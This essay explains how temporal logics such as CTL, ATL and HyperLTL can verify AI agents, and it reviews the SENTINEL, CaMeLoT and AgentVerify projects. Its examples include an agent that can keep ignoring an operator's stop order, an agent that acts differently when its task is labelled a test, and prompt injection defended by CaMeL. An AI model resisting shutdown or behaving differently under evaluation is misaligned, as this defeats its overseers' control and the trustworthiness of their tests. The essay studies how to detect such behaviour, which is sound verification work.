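Looking for a counterexample to G ¬halt is not enough to verify AG EF halt, which requires that the agent can halt from every reachable state. If the agent could also enter a trap where it repeats the same check forever, verifying G ¬halt would still fail, with the counterexample open, confirm, close, halt. That run shows that the agent can halt from its starting state, but not from the trap. In a finite model, one could repeat the verification from each reachable state, which amounts to building part of a CTL model checker by hand.

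Linear-time reasoning can still help prove that something is always possible. Lamport gives a method for doing this from a linear-time specification, and one way to build such a proof is through fairness. If every partial run can be extended to a fair one, and every fair run ends in *halt*, then the agent can reach *halt* from any point in any run. The second condition is an ordinary LTL property, but the first is a fact about the system that the LTL formula doesn't express, so this doesn't contradict the proof that AG EF halt has no LTL equivalent.

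### Who can bring it about

The quantifier E means that a continuation exists, which is less than many people want from a stop button. Suppose that in *confirm* the operator and the agent each make a choice at every step. The operator orders a stop or waits, and the agent complies or carries on. Together the choices determine the next state:

| | Agent complies | Agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator orders a stop** | halt | confirm |
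| **Operator waits** | confirm | confirm |

EF halt is true in *confirm* because the operator might order a stop and the agent might comply. Even AG EF halt is true. But the operator cannot force a halt, since the agent can carry on every time.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced a logic, ATL, for this distinction. ATL replaces E and A with ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, where C is a set of players. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F halt means that the players in C have a strategy that leads to *halt* whatever the other players do. A strategy is a rule that picks the next move from the history so far. If C contains every player, no other player can interfere, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ means the same as E. If C is empty, no player is working towards the goal, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ means the same as A. As in CTL, each temporal operator needs its own quantifier. A larger logic, ATL*, removes that restriction.

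The requirement for the stop button is

AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F halt

which means that from every reachable state the operator can force a halt. To evaluate the inner formula, one starts with the set of states where *halt* is true, adds each state where the operator has a move that leads into the set whatever the agent does, and repeats until nothing changes. In this game the procedure adds nothing. Waiting leads back to *confirm*, and ordering a stop may do so too. The formula is therefore false in *confirm*.

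If we repair the button so that ordering a stop leads to *halt* in both columns, the procedure adds *confirm* in its first round, and the requirement is true. The working and broken versions nevertheless have the same propositions and the same transition system, in which *confirm* leads to *confirm* or *halt*, and *halt* leads to itself. Every LTL, CTL and CTL* formula therefore has the same truth value for both versions.

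If the model recorded the operator's order as a proposition, the LTL formula G(stop → X halt) could express the difference. But that formula specifies the move that works, so whoever writes it must already know the operator's strategy. ATL helps when the right move depends on what the agent does, for example when the operator must revoke whichever of several credentials the agent is using.

Alur and colleagues call what EF expresses "collaborative possibility" and what ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F expresses "adversarial possibility". In their example, processors share memory, and none should ever be permanently locked out. Engineers had specified this in CTL with AG EF, which requires only that all the processors could cooperate to let the blocked one in. The ATL version requires that the blocked processor can get access whatever the others do. When a designer adds components to an agent that satisfies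 ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F halt, the larger system satisfies it too. This isn't always true of EF halt, because another component may block the run.

The basic version of ATL assumes that every player sees the whole state. A human operator usually doesn't, and can't use a strategy that depends on facts they can't see. Alur and colleagues show that with partial information, whether a system satisfies an ATL formula is undecidable in general, although they identify a decidable special case. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, say that ATL* is the dominant language in tools for verifying multi-agent systems. However, they knew of no work that had used such verification to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol.

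### When the agent chooses at random

An agent built on a language model usually samples its next action from a probability distribution. The path quantifiers A and E are crude for such an agent, because one bad run in a billion makes a formula with A false and one good run in a billion makes a formula with E true. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) therefore allows safety properties in PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic, as well as in LTL and CTL. PCTL replaces the path quantifiers with bounds such as P≤0.01(φ), which means that the probability of a run satisfying φ is at most 1%.

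Suppose the agent has a fault that sometimes makes it isolate a machine straight after a check, and that it leaves *confirm* with these probabilities:

| Next state | Probability |
|---|---|
| confirm | 0.50 |
| approve | 0.20 |
| close | 0.29 |
| isolate | 0.01 |

The requirement is that the agent isolates a machine without approval on at most 1% of runs:

P≤0.01(¬approve U isolate)

Let x be the probability, starting from *confirm*, that an isolation comes before any approval. With probability 0.01 this happens at the next step. With probability 0.50 the agent is back in *confirm*, where the probability is x again. The other two moves rule it out, because the agent either gets approval or closes the ticket and halts. So

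x = 0.01 + 0.50x

which gives x = 0.02. The requirement is false, even though the fault occurs after only 1% of checks, because the agent makes two checks per run on average. A limit of 3% would be met. The LTL rule ¬isolate W approve is false in either case and cannot distinguish a 2% fault from a 50% one.

Probabilities also change the result for the ticket that stays open forever. AF close is false in *confirm* because there is a run that keeps checking forever. But the probability of n further checks in a row is 0.5ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so the agent closes the ticket with probability 1. P≥1(F close) is therefore true without any fairness assumption.

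These calculations need the transition probabilities, which a language model supplies for one kind of step, the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses these probabilities to build a model in which each state is a text and each transition adds a token. A scoring function assigns each text a whole number, such as a sentiment score or a balance of male and female terms, and the PCTL formulas refer to these numbers.

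A full model would need tens of thousands of branches at every step, so Gross and colleagues prune it. At each step they keep the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α, or until they have kept k tokens. All the remaining probability goes to a terminal state, and generation stops after a fixed number of tokens. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of formulas such as F(gender > 0), "the text comes to lean male". Some of the results were:

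| Opening text | Property | New tokens | Language model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | leans male at some point | 5 | Mistral-7B | 3.65% |
| "The player won because" | leans female at some point | 5 | Mistral-7B | 0.30% |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | ends up close to the novel's text | 5 | Gemma-7B | 33% |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | ends up close to the novel's text | 5 | Gemma-2B | 6% |
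| "Our story" | stays above a readability threshold | 10 | Gemma-2B | 1.58% |

The figures are exact for the pruned model but only lower bounds for the language model, because a run that enters the terminal state doesn't count towards the property. For the "player" rows α was 0.8, so each step could discard up to a fifth of the probability, or more if it reached the 15-token limit first. Over five steps, pruning could discard about two thirds of the probability, so a result of zero would not show that the text never leans male. Pruning had a small effect in one comparison, where raising k from 9 to 32,000 for two tokens of Gemma-2B, with α at 0.9, increased the model from 499 to 9,637 states and the result from 0.4% to 0.5%.

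Size is the main obstacle to applying this to agents. The first Mistral result required 255,085 states and over 13 hours of computing for five tokens, while an agent may generate thousands in a run. An agent's behaviour also depends on what its tools return, which the language model's probabilities don't cover. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) combines PCTL's bounds with ATL's strategies, which can be used when some choices are random and an opponent makes others.

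### Requirements that compare runs

An evaluator may want the agent to act the same way whether or not its task is labelled a test. No single run can violate this requirement. A run labelled a test in which the agent seeks approval is fine by itself, and shows a problem only when compared with an unlabelled run in which the agent gets the same alert but does something else.

Requirements on sets of runs are called hyperproperties, a term Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined in 2008. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL to express them. A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers over traces, ∀π ("for every trace π") or ∃π ("for some trace π"), and each proposition after them is labelled with the trace it refers to. The temporal operators move along all the named traces in step.

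Let *Act* stand for the agent's six actions and *In* for everything it receives except the test label, such as the alert and the replies of its tools. The requirement is then

∀π ∀π′. (Act_π = Act_π′) W (In_π ≠ In_π′)

The formula requires the agent to take the same actions on any two runs until its inputs differ. *In* leaves out the label, so a difference in the label alone does not permit different actions. The formula follows a pattern that *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez, 2013) gives for noninterference, the security requirement that a secret must not influence what an observer sees. Here the label is the secret. Once a test environment gives the agent an input that a live one would not, the formula permits any behaviour from that step on, so a less realistic test makes the requirement weaker.

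Three agents show why LTL cannot express this. Each handles the same alert once with the label and once without, so each has two traces:

- The *cautious* agent gets approval and isolates the machine in both cases.
- The *dismissive* agent closes the ticket in both cases.
- The *inconsistent* agent gets approval and isolates the machine if the task is labelled a test, and otherwise closes the ticket.

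The first two agents meet the requirement, so an LTL formula expressing it would be true of all four of their traces. Those four include both traces of the inconsistent agent, so the formula would also be true of that agent, even though it violates the requirement.

CTL* can distinguish these three agents, because path quantifiers refer to several continuations. The CTL formula AF isolate ∨ AG ¬isolate, "every run isolates a machine or none does", is true of the first two and false of the third. But it detects only differences that involve isolation, and CTL* cannot express the general requirement. Clarkson and colleagues explain why nesting path quantifiers doesn't help. In a CTL* formula AAφ, the first A selects a path and the second selects another, but φ is evaluated only on the second, so it cannot compare the two.

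That explanation rules out only the obvious translation, but a counting argument shows that no CTL* formula expresses the requirement. Suppose a formula Φ did, and suppose each agent reads the label at the first step, then checks the alert some fixed number of times, closes the ticket and halts. Whether Φ is true at the root depends only on which parts of Φ are true at the start of the labelled branch and which are true at the start of the unlabelled one. Φ has finitely many parts, so there are finitely many such combinations. The number of checks is unlimited, so two different numbers, m and n, must give the same combination on the unlabelled branch. Φ therefore can't distinguish an agent that checks m times in both cases from one that checks m times in tests and n times otherwise, although only the first meets the requirement.

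Clarkson and colleagues also cite a proof that even the modal μ-calculus, which contains CTL*, cannot express some information-flow requirements. Conversely, HyperLTL cannot distinguish the late decider from the early decider, because its formulas are evaluated on a system's set of traces, and the two deciders have the same traces but choose at different points. HyperCTL*, which allows trace quantifiers anywhere in a formula, contains both HyperLTL and CTL*.

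Ordinary tools can check the test-label formula if the model is changed to run two copies of the agent side by side. The tool treats the pair as a single system and checks the LTL formula (Act₁ = Act₂) W (In₁ ≠ In₂) on it, a technique security researchers call self-composition. An evaluator can do the same with logs by running the agent twice on the same alert, once with the label and once without, and merging the two logs step by step. The merged log can reveal a violation, but no number of such pairs can prove that there is none.

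Sampling causes a further difficulty. An agent that chooses at random may act differently on two runs with identical inputs and identical labels, and so violate the formula while ignoring the label completely. A weaker requirement allows for this:

∀π ∃π′. (test_π ↔ ¬test_π′) ∧ G(In_π = In_π′ ∧ Act_π = Act_π′)

Every run must have a counterpart with the opposite label, the same other inputs and the same actions, so whatever the agent might do in a test it might also do in live use. According to Clarkson and colleagues, self-composition does not seem to cover formulas that mix ∀ and ∃ in this way. Their prototype checker handled such formulas, but only on systems of up to ten states. The weaker requirement also doesn't limit how often each behaviour occurs under each label. An agent that isolates machines without approval on 1% of test runs and 30% of live runs can satisfy it, because each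 kind of run is possible under both labels. Ruling out such an agent requires a logic that compares probabilities between runs. HyperLTL does not do this, and Clarkson and colleagues left it to future work.

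## Do recent agent evaluations that use branching time need it?

Two recent projects check AI agents against CTL formulas. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests simulated household robots controlled by a language model. *CaMeLoT* (September 2026) checks a tool-using agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Nearly all their formulas use only the quantifier A, and for these a linear-time formula gives the same verdict. CaMeLoT also has two templates that use E, and one of them needs branching time, at least for the kind of model CaMeLoT builds.

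### Testing household robots

Zhan and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2026, start from safety rules such as "if a dangerous appliance is on, it must eventually be turned off". They test language models at three levels:

- For *rules*, the model translates each English rule into LTL, and a program checks whether the result is logically equivalent to a reference formula based on templates by human experts.
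- For *plans*, the model breaks a chore in the simulator VirtualHome into subgoals, and a program checks the list against the LTL rules. Each model writes five plans per task.
- For *runs*, a robot carries out the model's actions in AI2-THOR, a simulator with more detailed physics. A program merges five runs of each task into a tree and checks it against CTL versions of the rules.

The table gives the results in percent. The last four models also receive camera images, and Zhan and colleagues tested them only on runs.

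| Model | Correct formulas | Safe plans | Safe and successful plans | Safe runs | Safe and successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | 91.9 | 87.7 | 55.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1 | 91.2 | 84.6 | 26.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 86.5 | 76.3 | 30.7 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5 | 96.5 | 88.8 | 34.9 | 15.0 |
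| Qwen3 14B | 29.1 | 38.2 | 34.1 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | 5.7 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | none | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5, with images | – | – | – | 67.8 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with images | – | – | – | 55.1 | 28.8 |
| GLM-4.6V, with images | – | – | – | 56.9 | 28.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, with images | – | – | – | 77.3 | 15.6 |

Scores are much lower for runs than for plans. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the robot's low-level controller, and one group of tasks supports this explanation. In these tasks, a lit candle had to stay at least half a metre from anything flammable, but the controller's routes passed close to towels. None of GPT-5's 100 attempts was both safe and successful. The simulator and the tasks also change between the two levels, so the difference in scores doesn't measure execution alone.

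Gemma 3 has the highest share of safe runs, mostly because it gets little done. On long tasks, 87.6% of its runs were safe and 4.8% reached the goal. Rules that only restrict behaviour are easy to satisfy by doing nothing, so the last column matters more. Some of the safety of the models with images may be due to choosing one action at a time, while the text-only models committed to a whole sequence in advance.

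Zhan and colleagues also compared the formulas with a language-model judge. The judge recognised 95% of the safe runs but got nearly 83% of the unsafe ones wrong, either by calling them safe or by blaming the wrong part. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 then revised its actions up to three times, using feedback from either the formulas or the judge. Counterexamples from the formulas raised its share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the judge's comments. Task success rose by about the same amount with either kind of feedback.

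This is good evidence for using formulas rather than a judge, although the agent that learned from the formulas had an advantage because it was scored with the same formulas. It isn't evidence for branching time, because LTL versions of the rules would have found the same violations.

### The same verdict, run by run

Suppose someone samples three runs of the incident-response agent:

1. open, confirm, approve, isolate, close, halt
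2. open, confirm, approve, isolate, halt
3. open, confirm, close, halt

Joining the runs wherever they begin in the same way gives this tree:

```
open
└─ confirm
   ├─ approve
   │  └─ isolate
   │     ├─ close ── halt
   │     └─ halt
   └─ close ── halt
```

Suppose the rule is that the agent closes the ticket after every isolation. In LTL this is G(isolate → F close). Runs 1 and 3 satisfy it, and run 2 violates it. The CTL version is AG(isolate → AF close). From the *isolate* node, one branch reaches *close*, but the other, run 2, ends in *halt* without closing the ticket. AF close is therefore false at that node, so the tree violates the rule.

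The two methods agree on this rule for any set of runs. If the CTL formula is false, some branch below an *isolate* node never reaches *close*. The path from the root down that branch is one of the sampled runs, and it violates the LTL formula. Conversely, any run that violates the LTL formula is a branch of the tree, so the CTL formula is also false.

The same reasoning covers all the kinds of rule that Zhan and colleagues describe (G ¬p, G(p → ¬q), G(p → F q), G(p → X q) and G(p → (r U q))), but not every LTL formula. With FX close, for instance, a tool that inserted an A before every operator could report a violation that no run contains.

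The main text of *SENTINEL* uses E for conditions about what the robot can reach, but according to an appendix, the checker uses only A. The safety scores are percentages of runs without a violation, so they don't require a tree either.

The tree does save time. The three example runs have 15 steps between them and the tree has 9 nodes, so a checker that works on the tree examines *open* and *confirm* once instead of three times. Zhan and colleagues timed both methods on three long tasks:

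| Runs | CTL on the merged tree | LTL on each run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 s | 1.72 s |
| 25 | 0.34 s | 4.35 s |
| 50 | 0.50 s | 8.96 s |
| 75 | 0.63 s | 12.95 s |
| 100 | 0.82 s | 18.00 s |

With 100 runs, CTL was about 22 times as fast. Some of that speedup may come from parsing rather than from shared beginnings, because the times include parsing the formulas, and a checker that handles each run independently may parse them again each time. In any case, the saving comes from the merged tree, not the logic. A linear-time checker could also read *open* and *confirm* once, store its position in the formula, and resume from there on each branch.

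Existential formulas would add less on such a tree than they appear to. For example, AG EF halt means "the agent can always still halt". The last step of a run has no continuation in the tree, so EF halt is true there only if that step is *halt*. If every run ends in *halt*, every node has a *halt* at or below it, and AG EF halt is true of the whole tree. On such a tree, the formula is therefore equivalent to the linear-time statement that every run ends in *halt*.

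Merging can also create choices that the agent doesn't have. The early decider, which decides what to do before it checks an alert, has the same runs as the late decider. Merging those runs produces a single *confirm* node with two children, which is the late decider's tree. A CTL formula about the options at *confirm* would then be true in the tree merged from the early decider's logs, even though it is false of the agent itself.

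Zhan and colleagues say their method can detect violations but can't prove there are none. They chose sampling because the full state space of a simulated household is too large to explore and nobody has a usable probability model of what the language model will do.

### Turning a plan into a model

A plan written as a program has branches before anyone runs it, and *CaMeLoT* uses this to check the whole program before the first tool call. It extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In CaMeL, one language model sees the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in restricted Python. Another model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as emails and returns values to the program. CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens.

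It does so by building a finite transition system:

- Each tool call becomes a state, labelled with the call and with whether each argument comes from a trusted source.
- An if/else statement becomes a state with two possible next states. The model leaves out the condition.
- A loop becomes a free choice between going round again and leaving.
- Variables record which tools the plan has already called.

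The model checker nuXmv then checks this system against the CTL rules. If a rule fails, CaMeLoT describes the counterexample to the planning model and asks for a repaired plan. In one example, the plan reads a chat channel, has the second model extract Bob's email address, and sends a message to that address. The address comes from untrusted text, so the plan violates AG(call_send_direct_message → recipient_trusted), and CaMeLoT rejects it before any message goes out.

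To see how much of CaMeL's checking could move to this earlier stage, the project rewrote CaMeL's security policies for AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. CTL covered 22 of the 28 policies. The other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who has access to a shared file at that moment. The project also ran both systems on 97 AgentDojo tasks. In 22 of them, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under either system. In the other 75, the systems agreed 59 times, passing 42 tasks and blocking 17. These tasks contained no injected instructions, so the agreement shows that the policies match but does not show whether they stop attacks.

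The project also includes seven rules for an agent in a security operations centre, whose job is similar to that of the agent in the running example. The rules appear below with shortened names. A tool's name is true at the step where the plan calls the tool, and a name ending in "_called" is true from that step onwards.

| | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Confirm the host before isolating it | A[¬isolate U confirm_called] |
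| S2 | Human approval before strong action | AG((isolate ∨ block_ip ∨ disable_account) → request_approval_called) |
| S3 | Isolation must occur | AF isolate |
| S4 | Resolve or escalate every ticket | AG(create_ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)) |
| S5 | No isolation straight after a scan | AG(scan → AX ¬isolate) |
| S6 | Create a ticket before strong action | AG((isolate ∨ escalate ∨ request_approval) → create_ticket_called) |
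| S7 | Do not block an untrusted IP address | AG(block_ip → ¬ip_tainted) |

For each rule, the project altered a safe plan by hand so that it broke the rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven altered plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one for S7. This was intended, because the other six rules concern several steps and CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time.

The experiment does not test whether branching time is needed. The safe plan is eight calls in a fixed order, so its model has only one path, and on a single path A and E mean the same thing. Even for plans with branches, deleting every A from each of the seven formulas gives an equivalent LTL formula.

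### History variables instead of past operators

S2 and S6 are rules about the past, but neither contains a past operator. They use the variable request_approval_called instead, which starts as false, becomes true when the plan calls the approval tool, and stays true. It therefore has the same value at every step as the past formula O request_approval, which means "the plan has requested approval at some step so far". Such a variable, added to a model to record that something has already happened, is called a history variable.

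The running agent's original transition system has one state for *close*, whether or not the agent obtained an approval on the way there. Adding a variable *approved* splits *close* and *halt* into two states each. The other four states don't split, because *approved* always has the same value in each. The model grows from six states to eight, and the approval rule becomes AG(isolate → approved), which an ordinary CTL checker accepts as input.

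More complicated rules about the past work in the same way. The formula φ S ψ is true at a step if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and φ S ψ was true at the previous step. A variable for φ S ψ therefore needs only this update:

new value = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ old value)

with false as its value before the run begins. For ¬close S approve, the variable becomes true when a supervisor approves and false again when the agent closes the ticket. Each new variable can double the number of states, although in practice the model checker reaches only some of the combinations.

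The drawback is that the rule's meaning now depends partly on the code that updates the variable. S2, for example, is described as "human approval before strong action", but its variable records only that the plan has *requested* approval. A plan that requests approval and then isolates the host regardless of the answer satisfies the formula. The variable also never resets, so one request covers every later action, including actions on other hosts. A past operator wouldn't solve either problem by itself, but O request_approval would let readers see from the rule what it depends on.

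### An until that demands too much

The description of S1, "confirm the host before isolating it", sounds like a prohibition. The formula A[¬isolate U confirm_called] is stronger, because U also requires confirm_called to hold eventually. A plan that closes the ticket because the alert turns out to be harmless, without confirming or isolating anything, therefore violates S1.

U and W give the same verdict under the seven rules because S3 requires every plan to isolate a host. A plan that must isolate, and may not do so before confirming, must also confirm. If S3 is removed so that the agent can dismiss false alarms, the verdicts can differ, and S1 must then use W or the form in S2 and S6, AG(isolate → confirm_called).

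### Testing the templates against linear time

*CaMeLoT* remarks that a linear temporal logic would have been enough for its examples. This is true of the seven rules above, but the system also derives requirements from the user's request. A language model picks from ten templates based on the request, and ordinary code translates its choices into CTL. The table lists each template, its linear version, and the number of test cases that use the template.

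| Requirement | CTL template | LTL equivalent | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some run calls a | EF call a | none | 4 |
| Every run calls a | AF call a | F call a | 1 |
| b only after a | AG(call b → a_called) | G(call b → a_called) | 3 |
| No b until a | A[¬call b U a_called] | ¬call b U a_called | 1 |
| a leads to b | AG(call a → AF call b) | G(call a → F call b) | 1 |
| After a, b is still possible | AG(call a → EF call b) | none | 2 |
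| After a, never b | AG(call a → AG ¬call b) | G(call a → G ¬call b) | 1 |
| No b straight after a | AG(call a → AX ¬call b) | G(call a → X ¬call b) | 1 |
| Only permitted side effects | AG ¬call u, for every other tool u | G ¬call u | 4 |
| a only when φ holds | AG(call a → φ) | G(call a → φ) | 2 |

In the 20 test cases, the formulas derived from the requests accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one. Fourteen of the cases use templates with an LTL equivalent, and the other six use the path quantifier E.

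EF call a is the easier of the two exceptions, because a linear-time tool can check G ¬call a and invert the answer.

AG(call a → EF call b) is harder. The example in the paper is a banking request that asks the agent to look through recent transactions and, if any seem suspicious, to change the password. CaMeLoT turns this into

AG(call_get_most_recent_transactions → EF call_update_password)

A correct plan reads the transactions and then has two branches, one that changes the password and one that doesn't. A faulty plan only reads the transactions. As with AG EF halt, no LTL formula can accept the correct plan and reject the faulty one, because every run of the faulty plan is also a run of the correct plan. The stronger linear rule G(call a → F call b) would reject the correct plan too, because it leaves the password alone when nothing is wrong. The remark therefore overstates what linear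 time can express, if the standard is an equivalent formula.

A linear-time tool can still check the template if the plan reads the transactions at only one state. The tool tries to verify G(call a → G ¬call b). A counterexample is a run that reads the transactions and later changes the password, which is all the template requires in such a plan. If the plan reads them at several states, one counterexample confirms this for only one of them.

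The need for E also depends on how CaMeLoT builds the model. The user wants the agent to change the password in every run where a transaction looks suspicious. With a proposition *suspicious*, LTL could express this as G(suspicious → F call_update_password). The model has no such proposition because it leaves out the conditions of if statements, so the CTL formula uses EF to require only that a password change is possible. This requirement is weak, because a plan that changes the password only when *nothing* looks suspicious has the same two branches and also satisfies the formula.

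The project also asked four language models to write CTL directly, to test whether they needed the templates. A formula counted as valid if its syntax was correct and it used only known names. A task counted as clean if all its formulas were valid.

| Method | Clean tasks | Valid formulas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 12 of 97 | 182 of 655 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 79 of 97 | 574 of 612 |
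| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 96 of 97 | 493 of 494 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 94 of 97 | 551 of 554 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with templates | 97 of 97 | 182 of 182 |

Haiku was the only model tested both with and without the templates, and they removed one invalid formula. The test doesn't measure whether a valid formula expresses what the user meant. On that question, Haiku with templates identified exactly the required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks.

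### Loops that never end

The model represents a loop as a free choice to continue or leave, so it contains a path that never leaves the loop. Suppose a plan creates a ticket, scans each attachment in a loop, and then resolves the ticket. On the endless path, the plan never resolves the ticket, so S4 is false. The real program can't loop forever, because CaMeL's version of Python excludes arbitrary while loops, and a loop over a list of attachments ends when the list does.

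*CaMeLoT* acknowledges that its treatment of loops can block safe plans. The remedy for this kind of false alarm is a fairness assumption that the program doesn't stay in a loop forever. This must be strong fairness if the loop body has states of its own, because the program can then exit only between iterations.

Only requirements that something must happen need the fairness assumption. These are S3, S4, the eventual confirmation in S1, and the termination rule AF done, which CaMeLoT also uses. The other rules are safety properties, so an endless path can't cause a false alarm. S1 wouldn't need the assumption either if W replaced U. Without the assumption, the planning model receives a counterexample that can't occur and is asked to repair a plan that has nothing wrong with it.

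### Similar checks in linear time

Other projects do similar work with LTL, so a model with branches doesn't require a branching-time logic. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), a language model converts a written plan into a transition system and the expected behaviour into LTL, and a model checker then checks one against the other. On a simplified version of a planning benchmark, GPT-5 classified plans this way with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.3%.

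*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) provides 23 LTL templates for agents' use of memory, tools and human approval, and checks them on recorded runs. Two of them use the past operator Y ("yesterday"), including G(high_risk → Y approval), which Fang describes as requiring prior approval for high-risk tools. Y refers only to the step immediately before, so an agent that gets approval, reads a file and then uses a high-risk tool breaks the rule. The operator O ("once") would match the description because it allows the approval to have come at any earlier step.

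On 15 invented scenarios, checking the complete run against the templates scored 86.67%, compared with 80% for simple conditions on each action. The simple conditions missed one more violation, a difference that is not statistically significant. A version that checked the rules while the agent was running scored 6.67%, because it looked only a limited number of steps ahead and most violations took longer to unfold. Dantas and colleagues rated *AgentVerify* at high risk of bias, along with 11 of the other 37 studies in their systematic review.

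Fang suggests CTL* as a future way to capture patterns that span more steps, but LTL operators such as F and O can already span any number of steps. Path quantifiers would add nothing for a recorded run, because each step has only one continuation.

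## Which kind of logic is cheaper to check, and which did engineers adopt?

Many rules for agents can be written in either CTL or LTL, so the choice could depend on how much computation each takes to check. CTL takes less by the usual measure, but the difference is small for short formulas and disappears or reverses in several related tasks. Hardware companies began with CTL and later moved to linear-time languages, more because of what engineers could express than because of speed.

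### Checking CTL by labelling states

A CTL model checker works through a formula from the inside out. For each part of the formula, it finds all the states where that part is true. Here is a small, faulty version of the agent, which repeats the isolation command forever once it has started:

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| confirm (start) | confirm, approve, halt |
| approve | isolate |
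| isolate | isolate |
| halt | halt |

In the requirement AG EF halt, the innermost part, *halt*, is true only in the state of that name. To find where EF halt is true, the checker starts with a set containing only that state, adds every state that has a move into the set, and repeats until nothing changes. The first round adds *confirm*, and the second adds nothing because only *confirm* itself leads to *confirm*.

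To check AG EF halt, the checker starts with the states where EF halt is true and removes any state with a move out of that set. It removes *confirm*, which can lead to *approve*, and keeps *halt*.

| State | halt | EF halt | AG EF halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirm | false | true | false |
| approve | false | false | false |
| isolate | false | false | false |
| halt | true | true | true |

AG EF halt is false in the starting state, so the agent violates the requirement. The checker handles the other operators similarly. For AF p, for example, it adds a state only when all its next states are already in the set.

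Whenever a state joins or leaves a set, the checker looks at the moves that lead into that state, so it handles each move at most once per part of the formula. If m is the number of states plus the number of moves, and n is the length of the formula, the running time is proportional to m × n. Here m is 10 and the formula has three parts, so the checker needs about 30 steps. As Vardi (2008) recounts in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, Clarke and Emerson first showed only that the time was polynomial in m and n, and later work reduced it to this product.

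### Checking LTL with an automaton

Labelling states doesn't work directly for LTL, because whether an LTL formula is true depends on which path the agent takes from a state. An LTL checker instead searches for a run that violates the formula. Suppose the rule for the same faulty agent is that it eventually halts after every approval:

G(approve → F halt)

The checker first negates the rule, which gives F(approve ∧ G ¬halt), "at some point there is an approval and the agent never halts from then on". It then builds a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the negation. Two states are enough:

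- In *search*, the automaton can read any step and stay where it is. If the step is an approval, it can also move to *caught*.
- In *caught*, which is the accepting state, it can read any step except *halt*, and it stays there.

This automaton sometimes has a choice of moves. It accepts a trace if some sequence of choices visits *caught* infinitely often. The checker next combines the automaton with the agent, so that each state of the combination is a pair:

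| Agent | Automaton | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|---|
| confirm | search | (confirm, search), (approve, search), (halt, search) |
| approve | search | (isolate, search), (isolate, caught) |
| isolate | search | (isolate, search) |
| isolate | caught | (isolate, caught) |
| halt | search | (halt, search) |

Finally, the checker searches for a cycle that is reachable from the start and contains an accepting state. The pair (isolate, caught) forms such a cycle because it leads back to itself. The corresponding run is confirm, approve, isolate, isolate, …, which violates the rule. If no such cycle existed, every run would satisfy the rule.

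Negating the formula at the beginning means the checker doesn't have to turn an automaton for the formula into one for its negation. The general method for doing that can make the automaton exponentially larger.

Even so, the automaton for an LTL formula can be large. Each state records which parts of the formula must hold from that point on, and n parts allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Vardi gives the resulting bound on checking time as m × 2^O(n), where m is the size of the model and O(n) means at most a constant times n. The bound therefore grows linearly with the size of the model, as for CTL, but exponentially with the size of the formula.

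To put numbers on these bounds, suppose the model has ten million states and moves, the exponent is exactly n, and a computer performs 100 million steps per second:

| Formula length | CTL, m × n | LTL, m × 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1 second | 1.7 minutes |
| 20 | 2 seconds | 29 hours |

These are worst cases. G(approve → F halt) has length 5, counting operators and propositions, so the bound allows up to 32 automaton states, but the automaton above has only two. The LTL search would then take about 0.2 seconds, less than the CTL bound.

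Model size is usually the greater problem for both logics. Ten more yes-or-no variables in a program can multiply m by 1,024. Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli defended linear time in 1985 by arguing that specifications are short and models are large, so checking time should be judged by how it grows with the model.

### Complexity classes

The table gives the standard results for model checking and for satisfiability (whether any system satisfies a formula). Before anyone builds a model, a satisfiability check can reveal that two rules for an agent contradict each other.

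| Logic | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL* | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

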